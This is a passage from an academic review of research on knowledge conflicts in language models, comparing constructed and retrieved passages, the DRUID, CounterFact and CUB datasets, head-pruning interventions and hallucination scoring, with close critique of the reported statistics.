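
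Fierro and colleagues also tested whether changeable facts are easier to override. Their prompts began with "Imagine that" and then gave a false replacement for a fact the model knew. Five of the six models adopted the replacement more often for changeable facts than for facts with a single fixed answer. Falcon's rates, for example, were 61.0% and 44.9%.

DynamicQA had found the opposite. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, ran each study's method on the other's data and found that the result depends heavily on the choice of facts. More than half of the supposedly changing facts in DynamicQA had only one more recorded edit on Wikipedia than the static ones, and such an edit may only correct an error. The result also depended on model size. With MuLan's facts and prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 adopted replacements more often for changeable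 facts (47.4% against 37.7%), but the 1-billion and 12-billion versions showed almost no difference.

All of these replacements were invented. WikiRecentChanges makes a similar comparison with more realistic passages, where the higher acceptance rate for changeable facts mostly disappears. Qwen-3-8B accepted 86.2% of false changes and 87.2% of false claims about stable facts.

### Functions declared deprecated

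A model's knowledge of software can also become outdated. Developers of a programming library may deprecate a function, which means they advise against using it and often remove it later. A model trained on older code may keep using the function even when the prompt includes information about the change.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, studied this situation in three Llama 3 models using only artificial conflicts. They had a model solve a Python exercise, used a program to pick out a function in the solution, and inserted its name into a template that described it as "deprecated and removed". Other templates removed a basic operator or replaced a function with an identical one whose name began with "new_". Some templates attributed the change to the latest version of Python, others to an imaginary language. The comparison questions, about world capitals and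 Olympic winners, also came from templates.

The models mostly ignored the notices, and even the largest, with 8 billion parameters, used the supposedly removed function in about 83% of its programs. Bae and colleagues then trained probes to detect which source the model relied on. Within one type of task, the probes were highly accurate, reaching 100% on code in many layers. However, Bae and colleagues list equal numbers of conflicting and true statements for the code data, so the probe may have learned to recognise a deprecation notice rather than to predict whether the model would follow it.

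Probes trained on the questions transferred poorly to code. In most layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, their accuracy was about 50%, the level of guessing. It rose in layers 18 to 21 and peaked at 80.65%. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 28.41%, so the probe misclassified most of the code prompts. The abstract highlights the peak, but a result from one of 32 layers in one model is weak evidence for a general signal of conflict.

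Bae and colleagues also steered the models by adding or subtracting a vector derived from the probe's direction. Their steering success rate was the share of cases in which the model switched to the intended source after not following it before. With a vector derived from the questions, the rate on code was 12.6% in the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 3% in the smaller ones. In the abstract, the 12.6% is described as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results table it is the success rate itself, and the table contains no random baseline.

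In the same model, vectors from the code tasks succeeded in only 8.4% and 13.8% of cases on the two sets of exercises. The vector from the questions therefore lost little in transfer, but because even the code vectors had little effect, this is poor evidence of a shared pathway. Both tasks used templates, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect carries over to a natural conflict.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the real changes that Bae and colleagues lacked. They gathered 270 updates from the release notes of popular Python libraries: 45 deprecated functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. They gave 11 models a short description of each update and asked for a working example. For deprecations, the models used the recommended replacement 59% of the time on average, and 95% when the prompt also included the official documentation.

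These models followed real deprecations far more often than the Llama models followed invented ones, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the deprecations being real. Ashik and colleagues explicitly asked for the new function, whereas Bae and colleagues asked for a solution to an exercise and mentioned the deprecation in passing. Many of the real replacements also existed before the models' training ended, so the models may have known them already. A fairer test would put real and invented deprecations into the same exercises, with notices of the same length.

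When models failed to follow an update, they usually did not go back to the old function. Of the 195 answers that ignored the update even with documentation and extra prompting, only 16.4% used the old interface alone. Ashik and colleagues examined only the generated code, not the internal pathways.

### Interventions on real changes

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, intervened inside models using 8,746 real changes of office between 2010 and 2024, such as new heads of government, chief executives and head coaches. Their prompts contain no passage, so the conflict is within the model's memory. They study cases in which a model has learned both the old and the new office-holder, but favours the old one when asked without a date and the new one when the question includes a date. This occurred in 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes for which the model could recall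 the new name.

The researchers ran the dated question and saved the model's internal vector at the last position of the prompt. They then inserted that vector at the same layer while the model processed the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the model's preference to the new office-holder in 72% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B that layer was the last one, where the vector already contains most of the answer to the dated question, so a high success rate there does not show where the model chooses between the names.

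They also added the average difference between dated and undated vectors to the undated run. This switched 29% to 62% of the answers, depending on the model, while a random vector of the same length switched 18% to 31%. The advantage was large in Qwen-2.5-7B (61.7% against 17.7%) but small in Mistral-7B (29.3% against 24.1%). In at least some models, then, adding a specific direction can switch answers about real changes more often than adding a random one. Hossain and colleagues tested no invented changes, so their results don't show whether the same direction would work on those.

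No published study appears to compare a model's internal activity on true and invented updates. WikiRecentChanges contains suitable pairs of passages, and several of the models tested on it have public weights. Researchers could locate the memory and context heads separately for each kind of update, then test each set of heads on the other kind of passage. They would need to leave out awards and confirm that the model has memorized the old answer.

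A close match would be unsurprising, because a model with no record of the change has little basis for treating the two passages differently. If the heads differed by more than they do between two halves of the true changes, the first explanations to check would be plausibility and the model's advance knowledge of the changes. Without a passage, the models answered 4.4% to 11.5% of the questions about changed facts correctly, which Wallat and colleagues attribute to early announcements and good guesses. Adding the edited Wikipedia sentences that Ouyang and colleagues collected would extend the test to real wording as well as real changes.

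## Evidence retrieved from the web

Hagström and colleagues used DRUID, their dataset of fact-checked claims and web passages, to test whether models treat real search results the same way they treat passages in constructed prompts. Many of these search results don't settle whether the claim is true, unlike the passages in most of the experiments described so far.

### Three datasets in one format

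The claims in DRUID come from seven sources, most of them fact-checking sites. One claim is that coloured blocks on toothpaste tubes show whether the ingredients are safe. The researchers removed sentences that nearly repeated the claim, then joined up to three of the best-ranked paragraphs from each selected web page into a passage of at most 300 words. Two people judged each passage. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

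Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with CounterFact and with ConflictQA, the dataset behind Xie and colleagues' experiments with fluent passages. ConflictQA pairs each passage that contradicts a model's memorised answer with background text that the model wrote to support that answer. A second model checked that each passage supported its answer. To remove unstable answers, Xie and colleagues showed the first model its own background text and dropped any question on which it changed its answer. This happened in 2.3% to 16.6% of cases on PopQA, their main set of questions. Some passages in ConflictQA come from Wikipedia, so the dataset is not wholly artificial.

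Both constructed datasets needed a new format, because the task in DRUID is to judge whether a claim is true. One CounterFact claim is that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC. The supporting passage repeats the claim word for word, and the refuting passage replaces the BBC with Google. For ConflictQA, the model's memorised answer becomes the claim. The new format probably matters little, since pruning attention heads in Pythia had much the same effect on CounterFact before and after the change.

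| Average or share | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of passage (characters) | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Word overlap of claim and passage (Jaccard index) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 172.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Perplexity for Pythia 6.9B | 113.4 | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| Passages with hedging words | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Passages that cite an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |
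| Passages insufficient to settle the claim | 0% | 0% | 50% |

CounterFact differs most from the other datasets on most of these measures. ConflictQA is close to DRUID in length and word overlap, but its passages are more predictable and contain hedging less often. DRUID's perplexity is between those of the two constructed datasets. A result that holds on CounterFact but not on DRUID may therefore be due to CounterFact's unusual one-sentence templates, and might not apply to other constructed text.

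In DRUID, 41% of passages come from fact-checking sites, whose pages often discuss the exact claim and give a verdict. The share is only 14% in DRUID+, a larger version that keeps up to 40 passages per claim, so keeping only the top-ranked results roughly tripled it. A search on a question that no fact-checker has examined would return less direct evidence.

### Passages that leave the question open

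The annotators judged 2,730 of DRUID's 5,490 passages insufficient to settle the claim and another 91 irrelevant. For the claim that Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala, one passage reports that Belize has taken Honduras to court over the islands and that Guatemala also claims them. With this passage in the prompt, Llama's probability for "True" rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and its probability for "None", the answer for undecidable claims, rose from 0.17 to 0.41.

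Insufficient passages are also common outside fact-checking. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient if it yields a plausible answer to the question, correct or not. They applied this definition using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. In Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies the passages. The larger models of the time often answered such questions wrongly instead of declining. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the true answer.

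Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied how such passages affect the internal representations of newer models. They paired each question with a document that helps answer it, one on a similar subject that doesn't help, or one retrieved for a different question. They then compared the model's final internal vector with the one for the question alone. Helpful documents moved the vector only a little, while unrelated ones moved it a long way in instruction-tuned models.

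This shift accompanied a refusal to answer. On TriviaQA questions that it could answer unaided, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B declined 97.6% of the time after an unrelated document and 61.8% of the time after a similar but unhelpful one. The base version still answered 89.4% and 79.5% of these questions correctly, respectively. Yeh and Li infer that models recognise uninformative text internally. The vectors are weak evidence for this because the final vector determines the next word, so it would differ between a refusal and an answer whatever caused the refusal.

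The refusals matter for research on pathways because an unhelpful passage can stop a model from giving an answer it knows, even when the passage offers no rival answer. Experiments that measure the gap between a memorised word and a word in the text cannot detect this effect. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026), a later paper that uses DRUID, also avoids it by excluding claims with insufficient evidence, on the grounds that a method can fail on them because of the passage. This makes the comparison of methods cleaner, but it removes much of what distinguishes search results from constructed passages.

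### How often retrieved text contradicts memory

Hagström and colleagues asked each model to judge every claim without showing it a passage. They counted a conflict when the model had called the claim true and the passage refuted it, or had called it false and the passage supported it. The table shows the percentage of passages that conflicted with Llama's judgement. The last column combines the two kinds of passage.

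| Dataset | Supporting passages | Refuting passages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.41 | 2.59 | 50 |
| ConflictQA | 28.83 | 71.16 | 50 |
| DRUID | 58.09 | 7.10 | 24 |

Conflicts are less common in DRUID than they appear in the text by Hagström and colleagues, which compares the highest figure from each dataset (97.41%, 71.16% and 58.09%). DRUID has 1,760 refuting passages and only 909 supporting ones, and the refuting ones seldom conflict with Llama's judgement. For Llama, conflicts make up about 24% of the passages that support or refute a claim and 12% of all passages. For Pythia, the shares are about 29% and 14%.

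The 50% rate in the constructed datasets follows from their design. Each claim has one supporting and one refuting passage, so an answer of "True" or "False" always conflicts with exactly one of them. This holds even though Xie and colleagues built this part of ConflictQA around the memory of an older model, Llama 2 7B.

Even 12% may be too high an estimate of conflicts with memory. The researchers deliberately included recent claims that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and a model can only guess about those. Llama called the claim false in 80% of the cases where a passage settled it, including most of those where the passage supported the claim. If Llama tends to doubt the sort of claim fact-checkers examine, a supporting passage will contradict its judgement without contradicting anything it has memorised.

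Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary questions and compared its answers from memory with its answers after reading all ten search results. The two conflicted on 19.2% of questions. Because the model read all ten results together, this rate doesn't apply to single passages. In these conflicts, memory was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%.

Conflicts were most common when about one result in ten contained the true answer. They were much rarer when none did, probably because a search that finds nothing useful returns irrelevant pages more often than pages with wrong answers. The rate of conflict therefore depends on the search system as well as the model.

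### A score for context use

To measure how far a passage moves a model's answer, Hagström and colleagues introduced accumulated context usage (ACU). It uses the probabilities of the three possible answers, "True", "False" and "None", before and after the model reads the passage. If P₀(t) is the probability of answer t before and P₁(t) is its probability after, the scaled change is

ΔP(t) = (P₁(t) − P₀(t)) / (1 − P₀(t)) if the probability rises or stays the same

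ΔP(t) = (P₁(t) − P₀(t)) / P₀(t) if it falls

The denominator is the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 and a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 both count as 0.5, because each covers half of the available distance. The score is then

ACU = ⅓ Σ_t D(t) · ΔP(t)

where D(t) is +1 for an answer that the passage should make more likely and −1 for one that it should make less likely.

Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the probability of "False" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and "None" falls from 0.3 to 0.2. "False" gains 0.4 of a possible 0.8, so its scaled change is 0.5. "True" loses 0.3 of 0.5, which gives −0.6, and "None" loses 0.1 of 0.3, which gives −0.33. Since "True" and "None" should both fall, their signs are reversed, and the score is the mean, (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.33)/3, or about 0.48.

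This formula gives scores from −1 to 1. Hagström and colleagues omit the division by three in their published averages, which therefore range from −3 to 3. On that scale, the example would score 1.43. The figures below use the published scale.

### Whether constructed passages exaggerate context use

Hagström and colleagues conclude that constructed datasets inflate estimates of context use. Their averages support this for some prompts but not for others.

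| Dataset | Llama, three examples | Llama, no examples | Pythia, three examples | Pythia, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| ConflictQA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DRUID | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When the prompt contained no worked examples, both models scored lowest on DRUID, which is consistent with the conclusion. With three examples, Llama's highest score was on DRUID, and Pythia's DRUID score fell between its scores on the constructed sets.

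The choice of prompt may explain part of this reversal. The researchers tried about 21 prompts on 390 samples from DRUID and kept those that produced the best context use, so the three-example prompts favour DRUID. In Llama's three-example prompt, they also asked whether the claim was true when there was no passage, but whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim when there was one. A model can correctly answer "Refute" to the second question and still call the claim true. In the prompt without examples, they asked about truth both times, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.84 combines the effects of adding examples and changing the question.

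The averages also hide opposite results for the two kinds of passage. These are the scores with three examples:

| Dataset | Llama, supporting | Llama, refuting | Pythia, supporting | Pythia, refuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| ConflictQA | 1.65 | −0.22 | 1.75 | −0.66 |
| DRUID | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Results on the constructed datasets overstate how much Llama uses supporting passages and understate how much it uses refuting ones. The larger number of refuting passages in DRUID doesn't explain its high average, which is still about 0.84 when both kinds are weighted equally.

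Most of Llama's high score on refuting passages comes from cases without a conflict. Llama had already called the claim false in 92% of the refuting-passage cases, so the score mainly measures a rise in confidence. Llama answered "False" slightly less often after reading these passages (1,528 times) than before (1,614 times).

Hagström and colleagues do not report ACU for conflicts alone. A rough substitute is to compare ACU on the type of passage that most often conflicts with Llama's judgement in each dataset. Llama scored 1.10 on CounterFact's supporting passages, −0.22 on ConflictQA's refuting passages and 0.39 on DRUID's supporting passages. DRUID's score is near the middle of the 1.32 gap between the two constructed datasets, so this comparison shows no effect of natural origin beyond the variation among constructed prompts.

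On the constructed datasets, the models also sometimes moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. Llama and Pythia both became less inclined, on average, to agree with ConflictQA's refuting passages after reading them, and Pythia did the same with CounterFact's. The wording of the templates may contribute. For the claim that Airbus produced the Honda SFX, Llama's probability for "False" fell from 0.64 to 0.37 after it read "Honda SFX, produced by Honda", and most of the difference went to "None". On DRUID, neither model had a negative average score for passages that settle the claim, although Pythia's average of 0.03 for refuting passages means it hardly used them.

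Other comparisons of constructed and natural material give mixed results. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for improving how models use context, found that many methods look better on simple synthetic data than on realistic data. *EnterpriseRAG*, which tests models on company documents, treats natural and synthetic conflicts as equally hard to recognise because the scores differed by only 0.038. But it had just 27 natural conflicts, so it could rule out only differences larger than 0.2.

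The agents that Sun and colleagues tested lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy when two supplied passages contradicted each other. On tasks where conflicts could arise naturally, the researchers compared questions on which the model held a confident wrong belief with other questions. Accuracy on the first group was significantly lower in three of the 15 comparisons, significantly higher in three and not significantly different in nine. These results give no evidence that natural conflicts cause the large losses seen with constructed ones, but they do not show that natural conflicts are harmless, because the two groups contained different questions.

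### Features of the text that predict little

Hagström and colleagues correlated ACU with features such as length, perplexity, hedging and word overlap, looking for a single property of real text that explained the differences. Researchers could add such a property to constructed prompts. In ConflictQA, models followed supporting passages more closely when these shared more words with the claim. In DRUID, this correlation and most others were weak. Llama made less use of long refuting passages in both datasets, but this pattern did not appear in CounterFact, where every passage is short.

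The source of a passage predicted how closely the models followed it better than its wording did. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when they came from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues suggest that such pages combine several helpful properties, such as assertive language and direct discussion of the claim. Their data can't rule out other explanations, such as the model having seen the same fact-check in training. A weak correlation also doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. For example, longer passages may contain both more evidence and more distractions, and the two effects could cancel out.

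### Why rare conflicts matter for claims about pathways

An attention head can determine the answer when memory and text conflict but still have little effect on a system's answers overall if conflicts are rare. Suppose that silencing a context head changes the answer in 60% of conflicts and in 1% of other cases. Silencing it would change about 30% of the answers on a constructed dataset where half the passages conflict with memory, but only about 8% on DRUID, where 12% of the passages conflict. The head works identically in both datasets, and the gap comes only from the share of conflicts. A weak average effect on retrieved text is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a different pathway there. Researchers would need to compare the effect within conflicts and report separately how often conflicts occur.

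The benefit of an intervention also depends on how often the retrieved text is right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show this for any fixed rule, such as always giving extra weight to the text. If π is the share of passages whose answer is correct, the rule's expected score is

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score on correct passages and S(0) its score on wrong ones. The result is a straight line, so a rule that does well on correct passages and badly on wrong ones can be the best choice for one search system and a poor choice for another. The formula assumes that the systems differ only in how often their passages are right.

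Pham Van and Tran tested this by altering only the facts supplied with each question. One method, AdaCAD, gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the facts were correct, AdaCAD raised Llama's score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong answers) from 55.7 to 66.8. When the facts were wrong, it raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7% on questions that Llama could answer unaided. The size of the disagreement between Llama and the text was almost the same whether Llama's own answer was right or wrong, so it could not show which source to trust.

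Strengthening a fixed set of context heads by a fixed amount pushes the model towards the text whether or not the text is right, and weakening them pushes it towards memory. On constructed prompts where the text is always false, weakening those heads always looks beneficial. In the conflicts that Wang and colleagues found with Google results, the text was right slightly more often than memory, so an intervention that always favoured memory would have given the wrong answer in just over half of them.

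## Whether head interventions carry over to retrieved text

Researchers have mostly located memory heads and context heads using constructed prompts. They can test whether these heads matter elsewhere by intervening on them while a model reads other kinds of text. CUB, a benchmark by Hagström and colleagues, includes the broadest such test. It compares seven methods for changing how much a model relies on its context, using 11 models and three datasets.

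Two of the seven methods are modes of PH3, Jin and colleagues' pruning technique. Context mode is designed to silence memory heads so that the model follows the text, and memory mode is designed to silence context heads so that it relies on what it has learned. The other five are fine-tuning, a search for better prompts, a procedure in which the model checks the passage's relevance and its own answer, and two ways of adjusting the output probabilities. PH3 needs access to a model's internals, and the researchers ran it on six of the smaller models.

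### How CUB scores an answer

Each dataset contains correct passages, which support the right answer; conflicting passages, which support a different one; and irrelevant passages. The main measure is binary context utilisation. With a correct or conflicting passage, the model scores 1 if it gives the answer the passage supports and 0 otherwise. With an irrelevant passage, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did without the passage. The published figures are average scores, as percentages.

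For example, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 completes "The White Stripes originated in" with "Detroit". If the prompt also contains a statement that the band originated in Bristol, the model scores 1 for answering "Bristol". If the prompt instead contains an unrelated statement about a comic created in Denmark, the model scores 1 only for answering "Detroit". With the unrelated statement, it answered "Michigan", which counts as a failure even though Detroit is in Michigan. The score for irrelevant passages is therefore stricter than a test of whether the model can still recall the fact, because it requires the first word of the answer to stay the same.

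### PH3's results on conflicting passages

Hagström and colleagues located the attention heads using CounterFact-style statements about facts each model could recall. For each dataset, they then used 198 validation examples to choose which of these heads to prune. They therefore found all the candidate heads with constructed prompts, but adapted the final selection to each dataset they tested it on.

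The table shows how often each model gave the answer supported by a conflicting passage, without any intervention and with PH3 in context mode.

| Model | CounterFact, none | CounterFact, PH3 | Natural Questions, none | Natural Questions, PH3 | DRUID, none | DRUID, PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 | 99.4 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 | 89.7 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
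| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 99.0 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 11.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 31.7 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 23.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 25.9 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 54.7 |

On average, PH3 raised the score by 35 points on CounterFact and by 8 points on DRUID, and lowered it by about 1 point on Natural Questions. Hagström and colleagues write that PH3 brings every model close to a perfect score on conflicting CounterFact prompts, but the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reached only 42.5%. They also report no comparable improvement on the other two datasets. That is true of Natural Questions, but two base Qwen models gained more than 26 points on DRUID.

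Despite the gains on CounterFact, context mode lowered the score there in all six models when the passage was irrelevant, by 18 to 62 points. The base Qwen 7B fell from 79.0% to 16.7%. An irrelevant CounterFact passage is a random statement about something else, so the model has to recall the answer from memory. Pruning heads that carry memorised facts should impair this recall, so the drop is some evidence that the pruned heads do carry such facts. It also agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that PH3 harms ordinary recall in Gemma-2b.

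Context mode had little effect on irrelevant passages in Natural Questions, changing scores by −4.1 to +0.5 points. Scores were already low, between 14% and 31%, partly because these passages come from the same Wikipedia page as the answer. For 14% of the passages, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading them, so some may contain useful information. DRUID's test set has only about 17 irrelevant passages, so a change in one answer moves the score by 6 points.

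### Why Natural Questions leaves little to gain

The conflicts in the Natural Questions passages are as artificial as those in CounterFact, although people wrote the surrounding text. Hagström and colleagues created them by replacing the correct answer in Wikipedia passages with a random date or a plausible wrong answer from a language model. PH3's failure on these passages is therefore evidence that it transfers poorly from one kind of constructed conflict to another, and it cannot be due to the conflicts being natural.

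The models also resisted these passages much less. One estimate of resistance is a model's score on correct passages minus its score on conflicting ones, since a model that ignored its memory should score about the same on both. On CounterFact, this gap was 44 to 74 points for every model except GPT-2 XL, which already followed nearly all the false statements. On Natural Questions, it was 3 to 11 points. Even that may be too high, because about a tenth of the altered passages checked by hand were faulty.

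Most failures on Natural Questions must therefore have another cause. Even with correct, unaltered passages, the base Qwen 7B gave the expected answer only 71.7% of the time. Silencing memory heads cannot help much if the model has misread a table or begun its answer with a different word.

PH3 gained 2.4 points in Pythia, but Pythia's score on correct passages rose by 3.2, so the improvement was not specific to conflict. A small gain alone would not rule out that PH3 removed the influence of memory, but the share of answers matching the original, true answer did not fall much on Natural Questions either. In the base Qwen 7B, this share went from 16.7% to 17.0%, whereas on conflicting CounterFact prompts PH3 cut it from 52.2% to 0.2%.

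However, these two figures come from different interventions. For CounterFact, the selection procedure pruned seven of the memory heads in that model. For Natural Questions, it pruned a single head in the last layer, which the researchers had labelled a context head. The procedure chose heads by their average score over all three kinds of passage, so it would have rejected a set that helped with conflicts but did more harm on the other two kinds. The published results do not show how pruning the seven CounterFact heads would have affected performance on the altered Wikipedia passages.

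Memory mode provides more evidence that some heads matter on both datasets. In the base Qwen 1.5B, pruning context heads located on CounterFact lowered the Natural Questions score from 44.0% to 19.4% on correct passages and from 41.1% to 17.3% on conflicting ones. The instruction-tuned version lost about 20 points on each. These heads seem to help the models read Wikipedia passages, but pruning them did not make the models return to their memorised answers. The share of true answers on conflicting passages stayed at 8% in the base model and fell from 16% to 13% in the tuned one. CUB has no control with randomly pruned heads, so general damage to the models could explain the lower scores.

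In the Qwen models, the damage may also be larger than expected from the number of heads listed. These models divide their attention heads into groups that share some calculations, and the published head numbers go no higher than the number of groups. Each listed "head" therefore appears to be a group of six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and seven in the 7-billion-parameter models.

### Other methods show the same gap

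The difference between datasets also appears when the prompt is rewritten instead of intervening on attention heads. Rewriting the prompt brought all 11 models to between 92.8% and 100% on conflicting CounterFact prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 2.6% to 100%, and the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B, which PH3 raised to 84.0%, reached 98.6%. On Natural Questions, a better prompt substantially helped only one model, the base Qwen 1.5B, which gained 16 points.

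Fine-tuning shows the same pattern, but more weakly. On conflicting CounterFact prompts, it raised the score of the instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5B from 31.7% to 93.2%, but that of the instruction-tuned Qwen 32B only from 4.9% to 18.0%. On conflicting Natural Questions passages, its effects ranged from a 21-point gain to a 17-point loss.

Hagström and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their starting prompts. For Natural Questions and DRUID, these contained instructions and two worked examples. For CounterFact, the base models received only a statement and an incomplete sentence, and the instruction-tuned models received a brief request to complete it. Because the CounterFact prompts were so weak, any method that leads a model to treat the statement as its source can produce a large gain. The researchers note that methods of this kind might add little when the starting prompt is already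 the best available, and this may be true of PH3 on CounterFact.

A model's confidence in its memory, measured as the probability of its top answer without a passage, also predicted its use of conflicting passages less well on Natural Questions than on CounterFact. Higher confidence went with less use of these passages on CounterFact (rank correlation −0.44), but the correlation was only 0.09 on Natural Questions. This supports the view that memory competes strongly with the text in the one-sentence prompts and only weakly in the Wikipedia passages, whichever method researchers use to change the balance between them.

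### Undecided claims in DRUID

Of the three datasets, only DRUID contains disagreements that nobody constructed. In CUB, Hagström and colleagues counted a DRUID passage as correct if it pointed to the fact-checkers' verdict on the claim, and as conflicting if it didn't. They didn't take the model's memory into account, so a passage in the conflicting category may agree with it.

This puts every insufficient passage in the conflicting category, because the fact-checkers always reached a verdict. Of 2,479 passages labelled as conflicting, 2,077 (84%) are insufficient to settle the claim, and their expected answer is "None". A model that answered "None" to everything would score about 84% on conflicting passages and zero on correct ones.

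In memory mode, pruning raised the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B's score on conflicting passages from 57.1% to 81.4% but lowered its score on correct ones from 87.8% to 3.1%. The pruned set contained both memory and context heads, and removing them seems to have made the model refuse to judge almost any claim. By CUB's measure, this counts as a 24-point gain on conflicting passages.

A milder shift of the same kind could explain the two large gains in context mode. The base Qwen 1.5B rose from 11.6% to 40.4% on conflicting passages but fell from 84.7% to 63.8% on correct ones. The base Qwen 7B lost 8 points on correct passages. If the models had simply followed the text more closely, both scores should have risen. The losses suggest that the models answered "None" more often even when a passage settled the claim, although some of the additional "None" answers were right.

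The pruned heads also had the wrong labels. On CounterFact, context mode pruned only memory heads in five of the six models, as intended. On DRUID, it pruned only context heads in four of the six. In the base Qwen 1.5B, the effects were the opposite of what the labels imply, since pruning ten "context" heads raised the score on conflicting passages to 40.4%, while pruning six "memory" heads lowered it to 1.4%.

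Heads can reverse their roles when the kind of text changes, as Li and colleagues found by replacing a false sentence with a coherent passage. In DRUID, the reversal may come from the scoring. A head that copies "Pakistan" from a sentence helps a model complete that sentence, but the answer to a claim is "True", "False" or "None", and the passage need not contain any of these words. Pruning such a head could make a model less confident in any verdict, so that it answers "None" more often and scores higher without making better use of the text.

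The dataset contains natural conflicts with memory, but CUB spreads them across its categories. For example, when a model answers without a passage that a false claim is true, and the passage refutes the claim, CUB counts the passage as correct. CUB records each model's answer without a passage, so researchers could separate these cases and compare PH3's effect on them with its effect on passages that agree with the model's answer. They would also need to locate heads on DRUID. Until then, the weak results could mean that other heads control these answers, or that no small set of heads does.

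### Changing the task but not the text

In the DRUID paper, Hagström and colleagues found that pruning attention heads in Pythia had much the same effect on CounterFact's statements whether the model was completing a sentence or checking a claim, so the change of task alone probably doesn't stop the intervention from working.

This partly answers the objection, at least for one model. It also suggests that the effect of pruning does not depend on copying a name into the answer, since the model now had to answer "True" or "False".

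The experiment covers only part of the difference between CounterFact and DRUID. The passages were still single sentences that repeated the claim or changed one name in it. Each gave enough evidence to judge the claim, so the experiment could not detect the shift towards "None" that may distort PH3's results on DRUID. Hagström and colleagues also do not report whether they pruned the same heads in both formats. If they selected new heads for claim checking, the result shows that the technique carries over, but not whether the original heads would work for claim checking.

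The DRUID paper concludes that its comparison of datasets casts doubt on whether internal mechanisms found with synthetic text apply more generally. This evidence is indirect, because the paper compares models' answers on real passages but intervenes on heads only in CounterFact.

### Starting from answers to retrieved passages

Researchers can avoid constructed prompts by starting with the answers models give when given genuine documents. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for components that behave differently when a model hallucinates than when it stays faithful to its documents. A hallucination here is a statement that the supplied text, though accurate and relevant, contradicts or does not support.

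Their main material was RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people had marked hallucinations. The tasks are answering questions, summarising news and writing descriptions from structured data. The model's errors arose in ordinary use, without researchers inserting false answers. Only the question-answering task uses text from a search system, since the model receives the article or data directly in the other two.

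Sun and colleagues analysed the chat version of Llama 2 7B with two scores. The external context score compares a generated token with the part of the text that an attention head is reading. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and averages their vectors from the model's last layer. If e is this average and x is the last-layer vector of the generated token, the score is the cosine similarity

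E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then average the score over the response.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a multilayer perceptron changes the model's prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions over words, one computed from the running sum just before the perceptron adds its output and the other just after. The score is zero if the distributions are identical and is larger the more they differ.

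Hallucinated responses had lower context scores and, in later layers, higher parametric scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur when perceptrons in late layers add too much memorised information and the model loses the information its copying heads have taken from the context.

They identify copying heads from the model's weights, without any prompt. A copying head tends to raise the score of any word it attends to. Heads that looked more like copying heads tended to have context scores that differed more between truthful and hallucinated responses, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. The published ranking uses the absolute value of a matrix property whose sign separates copying from suppressing, so as described it could rank a head highly even if that head lowers the scores of the words it attends to.

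In 77.5% of hallucination cases, GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to the relevant part of the text. The information seems to have been lost later, and Sun and colleagues suggest copy suppression as a possible cause. If they are right, the mechanism that Ortu and colleagues found in the false statement "iPhone was developed by Google" also acts on genuine documents, where it does harm by suppressing correct statements. Sun and colleagues did not test this by silencing the suppressing heads.

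### What the two scores measure

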